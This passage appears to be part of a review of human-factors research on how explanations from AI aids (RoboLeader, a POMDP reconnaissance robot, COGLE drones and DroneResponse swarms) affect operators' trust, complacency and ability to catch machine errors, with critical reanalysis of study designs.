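Since the error counts in the second experiment were inconclusive, the case for complacency relies heavily on decision times. Wright's (2016) dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, cites "reduced performance and shorter decision times" as the signs that ambiguous information had encouraged complacency. The idea is that longer messages take more time to read and think about, so a person who answers at least as fast has probably thought less.

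The first experiment casts doubt on this method. The people who saw plain reasons accepted the fewest wrong proposals but accepted them the fastest, in an average of 6.1 seconds, so speed alone would wrongly mark them as the most complacent. The average times also describe different kinds of people, because only 11 people in that group accepted any wrong proposals, compared with 18 in the group without reasons. The averages may include careful participants who made one quick slip in one group and habitual accepters in the other.

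Wright and colleagues acknowledge in their predictions for the second experiment that a fast answer can also mean an easier task, and they count shorter times as an improvement when they assess overall performance. The same two-second saving could therefore support opposite conclusions. Response times are also hard to interpret in this task because timing began only once RoboLeader had made its proposal, while the map icons and command's messages could arrive earlier. A participant who had already checked thoroughly and found that the road was clear could reject a detour in a few seconds, while one who had forgotten the message might deliberate for much longer and still get it wrong.

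The response times in the second experiment are uncertain. Wright and colleagues give the third group's average for wrong acceptances as 12.4 seconds in one analysis and 15.7 seconds in another, with the same 12 people in both. The second figure has a far larger spread, so a few very slow answers probably account for the difference. The second group's average is 14.4 seconds in both analyses. The third group, which saw report times, therefore accepted wrong proposals either faster or more slowly than the second group, which saw only reasons, depending on the figure used. Neither result is good evidence of complacency.

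Decision times are more useful alongside a record of where people looked. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) analysed eye movements from the version of the task with limited information. Participants given no reasons and those given the fullest messages made similar numbers of mistakes, but the paper concluded that the first group was probably being complacent, whereas the second had more likely been overwhelmed and had trouble putting the information together. This finding casts doubt on "complacency" as a description of what happened to the group with the fullest messages, even in the experiment where the reversal was clear.

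### What was wrong with the report times

In the first experiment, the second and third groups' messages differed only in the report time, so that is the most likely cause of the extra mistakes. Information overload is not a convincing explanation, because the report time added only one number. Overload is more plausible when someone is searching with several drones at once, or perhaps in the second convoy experiment, where a message could contain three dangers, three weights and three report times.

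The workload ratings from the first experiment also provide little evidence of overload. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ambiguous information increased effort. But the difference in average effort ratings between people who saw reasons with report times (72.3) and those who saw reasons alone (71.3) was negligible, and the average was highest for people who saw no reasons (76.3). The paper also found that the questionnaire and the physical measures of workload gave conflicting results.

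Ambiguity is a better explanation. The researchers told participants what the report time meant but not how to use it. Suppose RoboLeader proposes a detour around a possible bomb reported an hour ago, and command has said that the area is clear. The recent report could make the threat seem more credible than command's message, or it could be out of date. A six-hour-old report is also ambiguous, because a bomb may still be there but fog may well have lifted. Wright and colleagues suggest that participants who did not know how to interpret the report time deferred to RoboLeader.

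That explanation fits the results, but neither experiment tested it directly. A direct test would need a fourth group that saw the same report times with clear instructions for using them, such as to trust whichever message was newer. If that group caught as many wrong proposals as the people who saw plain reasons, the problem would be ambiguity about how to use the times. If it still accepted more wrong proposals, the times themselves would be a distraction. Comparing mistakes after one-hour and six-hour reports would also help, since recent reports should lead to more wrong acceptances if they made the threat seem more credible.

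A report time can count for or against the proposal, whereas the uncertainty notes in the base-defence experiments pointed only to possible weaknesses in a plan. This could explain why the notes helped and the report times did harm, although the tasks differed in other ways. The convoy results show that one extra item, which participants had no clear way to interpret, could cancel most of the benefit of a good short reason. That doesn't establish a general limit on how much reasoning an operator can use.

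## A reconnaissance robot that explains its own uncertainty

In the base-defence and convoy experiments, researchers scripted what the aid would show. A working robot would have to produce its own explanations from the calculation that led to its advice. Ning Wang and David Pynadath of the University of Southern California, with Susan Hill of the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote software that does this. From 2015 they tested it on people who searched a simulated town with a robot scout.

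### From a sensor reading to a sentence

The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model for choosing actions when some facts are hidden. "Partially observable" means the robot can't tell directly whether a gunman is inside a building and has to infer it from imperfect sensors. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the chosen action. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes a model that includes the possible states of the town, the robot's actions and their likely effects, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The model also includes a reward, a score that rises when the human teammate finishes the search in good health and falls as time passes.

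For each building, the robot's software keeps a probability of danger, called its belief, and updates it after every reading. In an invented example, a quarter of the buildings contain gunmen. In the robot's model, the camera misses gunmen 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm, while the microphone picks up suspicious talk in 60% of the buildings with gunmen and 10% of the others. At the café, the camera shows nobody but the microphone picks up a suspicious conversation.

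Out of 1,000 such buildings, 250 would contain gunmen. The camera would miss them in 75, and the microphone would pick up suspicious talk in 45 of those. In the 750 buildings without gunmen, the camera would always show nobody and the microphone would pick up suspicious talk in 75. This pair of readings would therefore occur in 120 buildings:

P(gunmen, given both readings) = 45 / (45 + 75) = 37.5%

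The robot's estimated probability that the café is safe is 62.5%. To choose a recommendation, the software compares the expected results of each option. Suppose the reward counts an injury as equal to a 100-second delay, and protective gear takes 40 seconds to put on and take off. Entering without gear then has an expected penalty of 0.375 × 100 = 37.5 seconds, slightly less than 40, so the robot declares the café safe.

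A template, which is a sentence with a gap in it, turns this into an explanation. Wang and colleagues wrote templates for different parts of the model:

- **Belief.** The software inserts the probability that its assessment is right: "I am 63% confident about this assessment."
- **Outcome.** It multiplies the belief in each possible state by the chance of injury in that state and adds the results. If gunmen always injure an unprotected visitor, the message gives a 38% probability of injury.
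- **Readings.** Each possible reading has its own fixed sentence, for example that the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation.
- **Sensor reliability.** The message gives the model's error rate for a sensor, such as a camera that misses gunmen 30% of the time.
- **Goals.** A fixed sentence mentions the effect on safety or time, such as that the gear will slow the person down a little.

These sentences report the robot's actual calculation, but the calculation can be wrong. Suppose the café camera is broken and misses every gunman. The same pair of readings would then come from 150 buildings with gunmen and the 75 safe ones, so the correct probability that the café is safe would be 33%, and the robot should recommend gear. If the model still assumes a 30% miss rate, the message will give 63%.

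### The first experiments

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2015), in *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations*, ran a pilot with 121 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person completed three missions, searching eight buildings in each. The robot scanned a building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then followed or ignored this advice when deciding whether to wear protective gear inside. Entering a dangerous building without gear was fatal and meant restarting the town, but putting on the gear took time. After entering, participants found out whether the robot had been right.

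Some people worked with a faultless robot and others with one whose camera could not detect gunmen. The faulty robot's only mistakes were to declare dangerous buildings safe, in about one case in six. Half of the participants saw only the robot's verdict, and the rest also saw readings from its camera and its detector for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. With the faulty robot, these readings raised people's average rating of how well they understood its decisions from 4.2 to 5.0 out of 7. The readings did not significantly improve mission success or trust.

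Wang and colleagues then added a second round with two new messages. One gave the readings from all three sensors, including the microphone. The other gave only a confidence figure, which the researchers call an explanation although it contains no reason. The 2016 analysis covers 202 people from both rounds. These are the averages for the faulty robot:

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence figure |
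|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Trust in ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Hit rate (calculated) | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Correct rejection rate (calculated) | 43% | 41% | 66% | 72% |
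| d′ (calculated) | 0.59 | 0.64 | 1.77 | 2.32 |
| c (calculated) | −0.47 | −0.55 | −0.46 | −0.58 |

The last four rows follow from the first two and the robot's error rate. Following a wrong recommendation adds to "advice followed" but not to "correct decisions", and overriding one does the reverse, so the gap between the two averages gives the share of wrong recommendations that people overrode. The results are approximate, partly because people who died repeated buildings.

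People accepted more good advice and caught more mistakes when they got the three-sensor message or the confidence figure. Sensitivity rose about threefold or more, while agreement bias hardly changed. The share of advice they followed did not change significantly, so measuring only agreement would have missed the improvement.

### Why two sensors were not enough

The two-sensor message failed because, when the camera was broken, it reported no gunmen whether or not any were in the building. A participant could work out that the camera was faulty and still not know which "safe" verdicts to doubt. Wearing gear everywhere would have been safest, but it took too much time. Participants in the convoy experiment similarly had no clear way to use the report times.

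With the microphone included, the message could contain a contradiction, such as no gunmen on camera but a suspicious conversation. The confidence figure worked for the same reason, since conflicting readings lowered the probability behind it. Both messages looked different when the robot was wrong, which is what a person needs to catch a mistake. However, besides adding the microphone, the researchers also shortened the messages by removing the two-sensor version's closing advice about gear.

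A later study used a robot that learned from its mistakes. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) summarises the result: people made more correct decisions when the robot explained both its decision and what it had learned than when it explained only its decision or nothing. Here too, naming the reading behind a decision did not help by itself.

### The faultless robot

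Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, report the results for the two robots separately, without the two-sensor groups. Explanations made no significant difference to any measure when the robot was always right:

| Faultless robot | No explanation | Three sensors | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed (and correct decisions) | 93.4% | 93.0% | 87.8% |
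| Missions completed | 77.4% | 91.7% | 94.7% |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 5.82 | 6.27 | 5.53 |
| Trust in ability (1 to 7) | 6.39 | 6.57 | 6.18 |

People who worked with this robot had little reason to study its messages. Nearly all of them already followed its advice, so the explanations could do little to increase correct acceptances, and the robot made no wrong recommendations for them to catch. The lower figure in the confidence column could be due to chance, but expressing doubt about good advice may lead people to reject it.

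The table also shows a weakness in the comparison. Everyone without an explanation took part in the first round, and everyone who saw three sensors or a confidence figure took part in the second. With the faultless robot, people in the first round completed about three-quarters of their missions whether or not they saw two-sensor messages, while both groups in the second round completed more than 90%. Something other than the explanations may therefore have differed between the rounds. One possible factor is dropout. Only 81 of the 100 people assigned in the second round remained in the analysis, and Wang and colleagues report that incomplete entries occurred only in groups that received explanations. If people who kept dying during missions were more likely to give up, the success rates of those groups would be too high.

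The figures for correct decisions are more reliable. They were no higher in the second round than in the first with the faultless robot, so a difference between rounds does not easily explain the 15-to-20-point gain with the faulty robot.

### A test with military cadets

A 2018 experiment avoided this problem by having the same people work with and without confidence figures, in varied order. For *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues recruited 61 cadets from a US military academy for eight missions of 15 buildings each. The robot again had a faulty camera and was wrong about three buildings per mission. A cadet who met danger without protective gear now lost three minutes, and the gear took 20 seconds to put on and 20 to take off. The limit was ten minutes, so a cadet who wore the gear in every building would run out of time.

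| | No explanation | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Identified the faulty part | 41% | 28% |
| Trust in ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |

By the same calculation as before, cadets followed practically all of the wrong recommendations when they had no confidence figure, and rejected about two-thirds of them when they had one. These estimates are rough, since the first comes out slightly above 100%. Wang and colleagues infer good calibration from the fact that cadets with confidence figures followed 79% of the advice from a robot that was right 80% of the time. The increase in correct decisions is better evidence than that match, which proves little because someone who followed 80% of the advice at random would be right only 68% of the time.

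Confidence figures made the cadets agree with the robot less often, but crowd workers who saw the figures agreed with it slightly more often than those who saw no explanations. Decisions improved in both experiments.

Cadets who saw the confidence figure felt that they understood the robot better, but they were less likely to identify which part needed repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that cadets without the figure did better because they had to work out for themselves what was going wrong. Not knowing which part is faulty may not matter for a single decision about gear, but it would matter to an operator who has to decide whether to use the same camera on the next mission.

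### What the trust ratings measured

In the crowd experiment, when both robots gave confidence figures, trust averaged 6.15 for the robot with a broken camera and 6.18 for the faultless one. The people who rated the faulty robot caught most of its mistakes, even though their high trust ratings look like over-trust.

Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, looked more closely at 105 of the participants. Trust was highest among people who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next, correct one. By the third mission, trust correlated more strongly with making correct decisions (0.54) than with following the robot's advice (0.28). People seem to have rated how useful the robot was to them, which depended partly on their own choices. Gurney and colleagues similarly found that people who had made more correct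 decisions with the same robot rated its benevolence and integrity higher.

### Why the same figure helped some people more than others

In *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018) went back to the cadet experiment and examined each person's sequence of choices. In one mission, the robot declared 14 of the 15 buildings safe. It was wrong about three of them, with 63% confidence, and right about the other 11, with 96% or 97% confidence. It correctly warned of danger in the remaining building, with 86% confidence. Anyone who ignored the robot when its confidence was below 80% and followed it otherwise would have made every decision correctly.

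The mission's time penalties lead to nearly the same threshold. Using gear added 40 seconds and an injury added 180, so gear was worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeded 40/180, or 22%. A "safe" verdict was therefore worth following only if the robot's confidence was above 78%. Someone who read "63% confident" as "probably right" and went in unprotected would have understood the number but overlooked how much more time an injury added than gear did.

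The researchers matched each mission to the closest of four common patterns. These are the totals across the different versions of the robot:

| Closest pattern | Missions without explanations | Missions with a confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Followed all advice | 160 | 10 |
| Correct throughout | 9 | 146 |
| Followed only very confident advice | 1 | 58 |
| Never wore gear | 76 | 34 |

Without a confidence figure, no one got every decision right, and the nine missions in the "correct" row only came close, by luck. With the figure, correct behaviour was the most common pattern, but in more than a fifth of missions the cadets' choices most closely matched following only very confident advice. Pynadath and colleagues describe these cadets as setting their threshold too high, at about 90%. They caught the wrong "safe" verdicts, but they also ignored the 86% warning and walked unprotected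 into a building that contained a real threat. They may have treated the percentage as a grade for the advice, when 86% confidence in danger is a strong reason to wear protective gear. The software could already generate a message giving the probability of injury, which might have prevented this mistake, but the experiment did not test one.

Three other cadets never wore gear in any mission where the robot gave a confidence figure. Pynadath and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation, because waiting for the gear took real time and the simulated death apparently did not bother the cadets enough. A clearer explanation would probably not have changed their minds.

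Practice seems to have helped. Eight or nine cadets made every decision correctly in each of the first two missions, compared with 16 to 19 in each of the last four. Only 11 made every decision correctly in all four of their missions with confidence figures. Six were consistently correct only when the robot looked like a machine and not a dog, and three only when it did not admit its mistakes. These groups are so small that the differences may well be chance.

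General trustfulness does not explain the differences either. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed the crowd and cadet experiments and found that a questionnaire on people's disposition to trust others did not predict how often they followed the robot. Whether they followed its first recommendation was a better predictor, though a weak one among the cadets.

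### How much this tells us about real operators

These experiments tested the confidence figure under favourable conditions. The robot had one fault, and another sensor usually contradicted the broken camera, so confidence fell when the robot was wrong. The cadets' robot could not represent a failed sensor in its model, so if the microphone had also picked up nothing, the message could have shown high confidence in a wrong verdict. Participants also found out after each building whether the robot had been right, so they could learn what 63% meant in practice. An operator who sends a drone along one of two routes may never find out whether the other was better.

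The stakes were also low. Crowd workers received $10 and cadets received course credit, and the only penalty for a fatal mistake was lost time. This may have encouraged people to take risks that a soldier entering a real building would not.

Participants also did not have to supervise a second robot, watch camera feeds or answer a commander. Wang and colleagues collected NASA-TLX workload ratings but did not analyse them in their main reports, so it is unknown how much effort the messages required. The three-sensor message took several sentences to convey what the confidence figure conveyed in one. Participants with nothing else to do used both about equally well, but an operator supervising several vehicles might not have time to notice that the microphone contradicts the camera.

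## Choosing between two delivery drones: the COGLE project

COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation) is an explainable AI system built around simulated drones that carry supplies to field units in the mountains. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes the user's task as deciding which of two imperfect AI-controlled drones is better for a given mission. In the user study, the explanation came after the decision, whereas the reconnaissance robot explained each verdict before the person acted on it. The explanations had only a small effect on how well participants learned to choose between the drones by themselves.

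DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded COGLE through a programme on explainable AI that it launched in May 2017. Printed Electronics Now (2017) reported a multi-million-dollar contract for PARC, the Palo Alto Research Center, which led a team that included Carnegie Mellon University and the Army Cyber Institute. The "common ground" in the project's name is a shared vocabulary. To create it, the team first had to connect the numbers inside a trained neural network to the ridges and clearings a person thinks of when looking at a map.

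*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the problem set for teams working on autonomous vehicles. An operator directs vehicles through a series of missions, receives explanations in a review after each, and then decides which future tasks to delegate to them. Deciding what to delegate is part of an operator's job, but it is a different part from stopping a drone that is about to make a mistake.

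### How a drone learned its route

*Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier stage of the project, in which a single drone brought supplies to a lost hiker. The simulated world was a three-dimensional grid. At each step the drone could either drop the package or make one of 15 moves. It could go left, right, straight ahead or diagonally forward to either side, while climbing, descending or staying level. The rules copied some limits of a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to keep moving and can't turn or climb sharply. Whether a package survived depended on the ground below and the height of the drop.

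The researchers used deep reinforcement learning to produce the route instead of programming it. In this method, a neural network tries actions, receives a score and gradually changes its choices to raise that score. In their version, one part of the network chooses an action and another predicts the total score from that position. If the prediction is 5 points, training makes the chosen action more likely in similar positions when it leads to 8 points and less likely when it leads to 3. Conventional code handled the loading, the search for the hiker and the flight home.

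The trained drone usually reached the hiker and dropped the package, but it sometimes took a bizarre path or circled the hiker many times first. This kind of training rewards whatever works, so it can produce habits that no human pilot would have. It can also leave gaps in ability. In a video game the same researchers used, their trained player never learned to walk around one marker to reach a more valuable one behind it, though anyone who watched it succeed on open ground would probably have assumed it could.

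### Working out what the drone responds to

To explain such behaviour, Somers and colleagues built a second model that imitates the first. They recorded situations in terms a person would use, together with what the drone did in each. Given a new situation, the second model compares it with the recorded ones and predicts the drone's action as a weighted average:

V = P₁v₁ + P₂v₂ + … + Pₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the action in the first recorded case and P₁ is its weight, which is larger the more closely that case resembles the new one. The researchers then calculate each feature's salience, which is how much V would change if that feature of the situation changed slightly. A feature with a salience near zero made little difference to the predicted action.

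The researchers tried this on a simulated loading module with deliberate faults. It always packed food and never packed water, whatever the hiker needed. The model's memory covered all 16 possible requests, since each of the four kinds of supply was either needed or not. The researchers entered a request that included food and first aid but no water. The model predicted that the module would pack food (1.0), leave out water (0) and probably pack first aid (0.68). Because these predictions match the request, they don't reveal the faults. But the salience figures were almost zero for food and exactly zero for water, which shows that the request had no influence on whether the module packed either. A user who understood this would know not to rely on the module when a hiker needed water.

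The method gave a less obvious result in flight. In one position, the drone had trees at its own altitude on every side except diagonally to the left. The model's output, rounded to the nearest action, predicted that it would go that way. The display marked the trees as highly salient and the gap as barely salient, which the researchers had not expected. They concluded that the drone was avoiding obstacles rather than seeking gaps. That is a reasonable reading, but a user could easily think the low bar above the gap meant that the drone had overlooked it.

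Somers and colleagues' explanation also differs from the reconnaissance robot's messages, which reported the calculation behind the robot's advice. It comes from a model fitted to the drone's behaviour, so it can be wrong about the reason for an action even when it predicts the action. Averaging similar cases can also produce an action the drone never took. If the drone had turned left in half of them and right in the other half, the average would be straight ahead.

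Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2021) extend the idea in *Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture*. They propose modelling the human user in the same way as the trained system, so that software can find where the two diverge and explain that point. The 2019 work did not test any of these displays on users, so they provide no evidence about operators' decisions.

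### "What", "why" and "where"

Stefik and colleagues used three kinds of explanation for the choice between two drones. "What" explanations compare in words what each drone does on the mission. "Why" explanations, also in words, trace the difference to the drones' competencies, meaning what each has learned to do. "Where" explanations mark risks on the map to help the user interpret the flight plans.

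An invented mission shows how they fit together. A patrol behind a ridge needs a first-aid kit. Drone A flies straight over the ridge at altitude 4. The patrol is only two squares beyond it, and a drone can descend one level per move, so drone A arrives at altitude 2 and drops the kit from there. Drone B takes a longer route through the valley, arrives at altitude 1 and drops the kit onto grass. Suppose kits often break when they fall from altitude 2. Drone B is then the better choice, although drone A's route looks better on the map. The explanations might be:

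- **What:** Drone A arrives sooner but drops the kit from higher up. Drone B arrives later and makes a low drop.
- **Why:** Drone A has not learned to circle and lose height when it is short of room.
- **Where:** The map highlights the ridge and the short stretch between it and the patrol.

Explaining why a drop failed takes evidence, because one bad drop could have many causes. Stefik and colleagues determined competencies by experimenting with counterfactuals, which are versions of events with something changed. In this example, the software could move the patrol four squares further from the ridge and fly the mission again. If drone A now arrives low and the kit survives, the lack of room was the problem. If the kit still breaks, there must be another cause.

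### The user study

Stefik and colleagues call their experiment a model induction study. Participants had to work out from examples what each drone was good at, and the researchers measured whether participants could then identify the better drone for a mission. Participants saw the explanations after making each decision, so they could use them only on later missions.

Explanations had a small positive effect, but participants did not learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did. Someone guessing between two drones would be right about half the time, so even a modest score on such a test can look respectable.

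In the base-defence and convoy experiments, people accepted or rejected a recommendation. COGLE's participants chose between the drones themselves, without advice to accept or override. The study therefore has no hit rate or correct rejection rate, and it can't show whether the explanations would have caused over-trust. Its advantage over those experiments is that nobody could score well simply by agreeing with the machine, so any gain from the explanations had to come from learning.

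### Explanations before and after the decision

Suppose a participant in the invented mission chooses drone A for its shorter route and reads the explanations after the kit has broken. On the next mission, the patrol needs help quickly and is on open ground far beyond the ridge, where drone A has plenty of room to descend. A participant who has learned that drone A needs this room will choose it, but one who remembers only that drone B was better last time will choose wrongly.

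An explanation given after the decision can help only if the participant understands it, remembers it, recognises when it applies and weighs it against everything else about the new mission. If any of these steps fails, the score will not improve, even if the explanation was clear and would have changed the first decision had it come earlier.

An explanation given before the decision needs to achieve less, because the participant only has to understand that drone A will drop the kit from too high on this mission, and can then forget it. Looking back on the project, Stefik and colleagues similarly suggest that supporting a joint decision by the user and the AI, with explanations beforehand, is a better setting for problems of this kind. The user study did not test this suggestion.

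Such a test would also be easier to misread. If people choose the better drone 60% of the time unaided and the AI's recommendation is right 85% of the time, participants who see the recommendation with its reasons and always follow it will score 85%. The 25-point gain would seem to show that explanations help, even though these participants overrode none of the wrong recommendations and might not have read the reasons. If they had read the reasons and caught a third of the AI's mistakes without rejecting any good advice, they would have scored 90%, and only the last five points would be evidence of better overriding. A test that shows the explanation earlier therefore needs a baseline in which participants see the recommendation without the reasons.

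### Why the explanations taught so little

Timing may not be the only reason. Stefik and colleagues also discuss how complex combinatorial problems create difficulties for users, machine learning and user studies. In these problems, the right answer depends on how several factors combine, and the number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. The loading module already had 16 possible requests. Adding three more yes-or-no features, such as a ridge on the route, trees at the drop point and a long flight, would make 128 kinds of mission. Twenty practice missions would cover at most 16% of them.

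People can cope with many combinations if each factor counts the same way every time, because they can learn the factors one by one. Learning is much harder when factors interact. A ridge affects drone A only when the patrol is close behind it, so a participant who sees one mission of each kind may conclude only that ridges sometimes matter. The drones' learned flying adds to the difficulty, because if a drone flies in ways that follow no rule a person would recognise, an accurate account of one flight may be a poor guide to the next.

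The study can't show whether the main problem was the timing of the explanations or the difficulty of the missions. Testing this would require giving some participants explanations before they choose and others afterward, on both the original missions and simpler ones. If explanations given beforehand worked well on the original missions, the main problem would be timing. If they also failed there but worked on the simpler missions, it would be difficulty.

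*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 DARPA presentation by Turek, summarises user studies from the whole DARPA programme, with about 12,700 participants. The results suggest that a task had to be hard enough for an explanation to help, but that the mental effort of interpreting the explanation could hinder performance. COGLE's missions were certainly hard enough. Turek also reports that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, which would help operators override it when they should. But the programme's tasks ranged from answering questions about images to reviewing a drone's flight, so these results are weak evidence about any particular task.

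### Overriding a drone in flight

An operator who sees a drone heading for a ridge already has a specific decision to make. A live explanation can arrive in time for that decision, and the operator does not have to apply a lesson from one mission to another. COGLE's small effect is therefore a poor reason to expect live explanations to fail. Finding out whether they work requires experiments with explanations given during flight.

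The combinatorial difficulty only partly carries over to supervising a drone in flight. Before launch, the user compares two whole missions, with their routes, loads and drops, but during a flight, the operator may only have to decide whether to let the drone cross the next ridge. That decision is easier, but the operator has less time to make it. Of the three kinds of explanation, "where" seems the most promising, because an operator can compare a highlighted hazard with the map or the camera picture at a glance. It would not help with a hazard missing from the software's map. The salience bars seem least suitable, because Somers and colleagues intended them for rewinding a flight to the point where it began to look odd, and found the flight version harder to interpret than their other displays.

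Learning after the mission could, however, help operators recognize a drone's odd habits. An operator who has never seen a drone circle a hiker three times may take over just as it is about to make a good drop. An operator who knows the habit from earlier reviews can leave the drone alone, but may also ignore one that is circling because something has broken. A sentence on the screen during the flight could distinguish the two cases, if the software can detect the fault.

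The choice between two drones also leaves out the option of rejecting both, which matters in the field because every available drone may lack some skill the mission needs. As a proof of concept, COGLE's team automatically combined knowledge from several imperfect AI pilots and obtained better plans than the individual pilots had found. During a flight, an operator has no such alternative plan unless the software offers one. Explaining why drone A will drop the kit from too high is of limited use if the operator's only alternative is to send the drone home.

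## Search and rescue with several drones: explanations under time pressure

When four drones search for a missing person together, two may change course within seconds of each other, and the operator may not finish reading the first explanation before the second appears. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied a display built for this situation. They concluded that detailed explanations overloaded people and that explanations made automation bias worse. Their results give some support to the claim about overload but can't show whether the claim about automation bias is true.

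### Pop-ups and explanation boxes

The display belongs to DroneResponse, a system for emergency searches with several small drones. Each drone runs image-recognition software and changes its behaviour on its own. When it detects mist, it flies lower and slower so that its camera can still pick out people. When it detects a person, it stops searching and follows them. The operator sees a map of the drones beside their video streams and can check a detection against the video.

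Agrawal and Cleland-Huang chose to have DroneResponse show explanations automatically because search missions leave operators little time to ask for them. In their first version, a box explained each event in detail. When 26 students from a drone software course reviewed recordings of it, 83% had information overload, meaning they could not understand or check all the events that happened at once.

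The researchers then split the explanation into two parts. A short pop-up beside the drone's icon states the event and the drone's action, such as flying lower and slower in mist. A larger box adds the video frames used for the detection and the changes to the flight, but it appears only when the drone's confidence is below a set threshold. When confidence is high, a coloured border around the drone's information panel replaces the box.

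This threshold reduces reading, but the operator gets the least help when the software is wrong and its confidence is high. The cadets' reconnaissance robot had a similar weakness.

### Five recorded missions

For the main study, the researchers recorded five simulated missions of about 90 seconds each. They analysed answers from 78 crowd workers, who each watched one recording (about 16 per mission). Seven people with drone experience, including pilots and developers, watched all five. The researchers froze the video after a drone had explained its behaviour and asked viewers to describe what was happening. The crowd workers then answered multiple-choice questions.

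In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. In another, a drone correctly reported mist. Two recordings showed the same pair of events, a real person and a false report of mist, with brief explanations in one and detailed explanations in the other. In the last, one drone had a mechanical failure and asked the operator to take control while another changed its route. These are the crowd workers' results:

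| | False person | Real mist | Real person, false mist (brief) | Real person, false mist (detailed) | Failure and rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission status judged correctly | 23% | 62.5% | 39.5% | 32% | 49% |
| Understood what every reporting drone was doing | 87.5% | 100% | 64% | 48% | 70% |
| Median workload (NASA-TLX) | 66 | 72.5 | 86 | 84.5 | 74 |
| Comments that objects were hard to recognise | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
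| Comments that things happened too fast | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

"Mission status" is the share of correct answers about what triggered the drones' actions, how their speed and altitude changed, and whether the actions were justified. It is not a correct rejection rate, because a viewer who took the false person for a real one could lose marks on several questions, and one who didn't could still lose marks for missing a change in altitude.

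### Did the explanations make automation bias worse?

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations "exacerbated the issue of automation bias". They base this mainly on the gap between 23% for the false person and 62.5% for the real mist, and add that five of the seven experts also accepted the false detection. They read both results as a tendency to agree with the explanations.

But the gap could appear even if the explanations had no effect. Viewers who believed every drone report without reading the reasons would score well when the drone was right and badly when it was wrong. The gap therefore suggests, at most, that people tended to accept what the drones reported.

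Every recording showed some explanation, so there is no baseline for judging whether explanations strengthened this tendency. The explanation helped slightly if six of the seven experts would have accepted the false person without it, but did serious harm if only two would have. The sample is also tiny, and two rejections out of seven are compatible with a true rate of correct rejection anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

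The two missions also differed in subject, not just in whether the drone was correct, since one was about a person and the other about the weather. Ten of the 15 comments that objects in the video were hard to recognise came from people who watched the mission in which the drone wrongly identified a person. An ambiguous shape seen from the air may be harder to judge than mist.

The viewers' accounts support this. Of those who watched the false person, 81% said they had examined the video stream or wanted to, almost the same as the 83% who said so for the real mist. Many who watched the false person seem to have tried to check and missed the mistake. That would not be automation bias, and a sharper or closer picture would help them more than a shorter explanation.

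A proper test would use one recording of a false detection and one of a real detection, each in several versions. In this display, "person detected" is both the claim to be judged and the reason for the drone's action, so the version without an explanation would show only that the drone had left its search pattern and begun to follow something. Other groups would see the pop-up or the full box, and everyone would have a button for calling off the tracking. The test would need roughly 90 people in each group, instead of 16, to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the correct rejection rate from 50% to 30%.

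### What the recordings show about detail

The evidence on the level of detail is better, because two of the recordings showed the same kinds of events. Of the crowd workers who saw brief explanations, 64% understood both the events and how the drones responded, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed explanations. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that a display should show only what the operator needs for an immediate decision.

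That is sensible advice, but the difference amounts to two or three people. With about 16 viewers per recording, its standard error is about 17 percentage points, as large as the difference. The researchers report no significance test. They also report that only 25% of those who saw the detailed version recognised that a drone had switched from searching to tracking. This is hard to reconcile with 48% understanding both events, unless the two figures were scored by different standards.

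The true effect of overload could also be larger than reported, because the researchers discarded 31 responses as vague or irrelevant. Some may have come from careless workers, but others may have come from people who could not follow the mission.

The workload ratings suggest that reading was not the main burden. Median workload was 86 with brief explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones, so the extra text did not make the task feel harder. Both figures were well above those for a single event. Yet the mission with a mechanical failure and a rerouted drone, which also had two events, had a median of only 74. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang attribute this to viewers being able to follow that mission without switching between the map and the video, whereas they needed the video to check for a person or mist.

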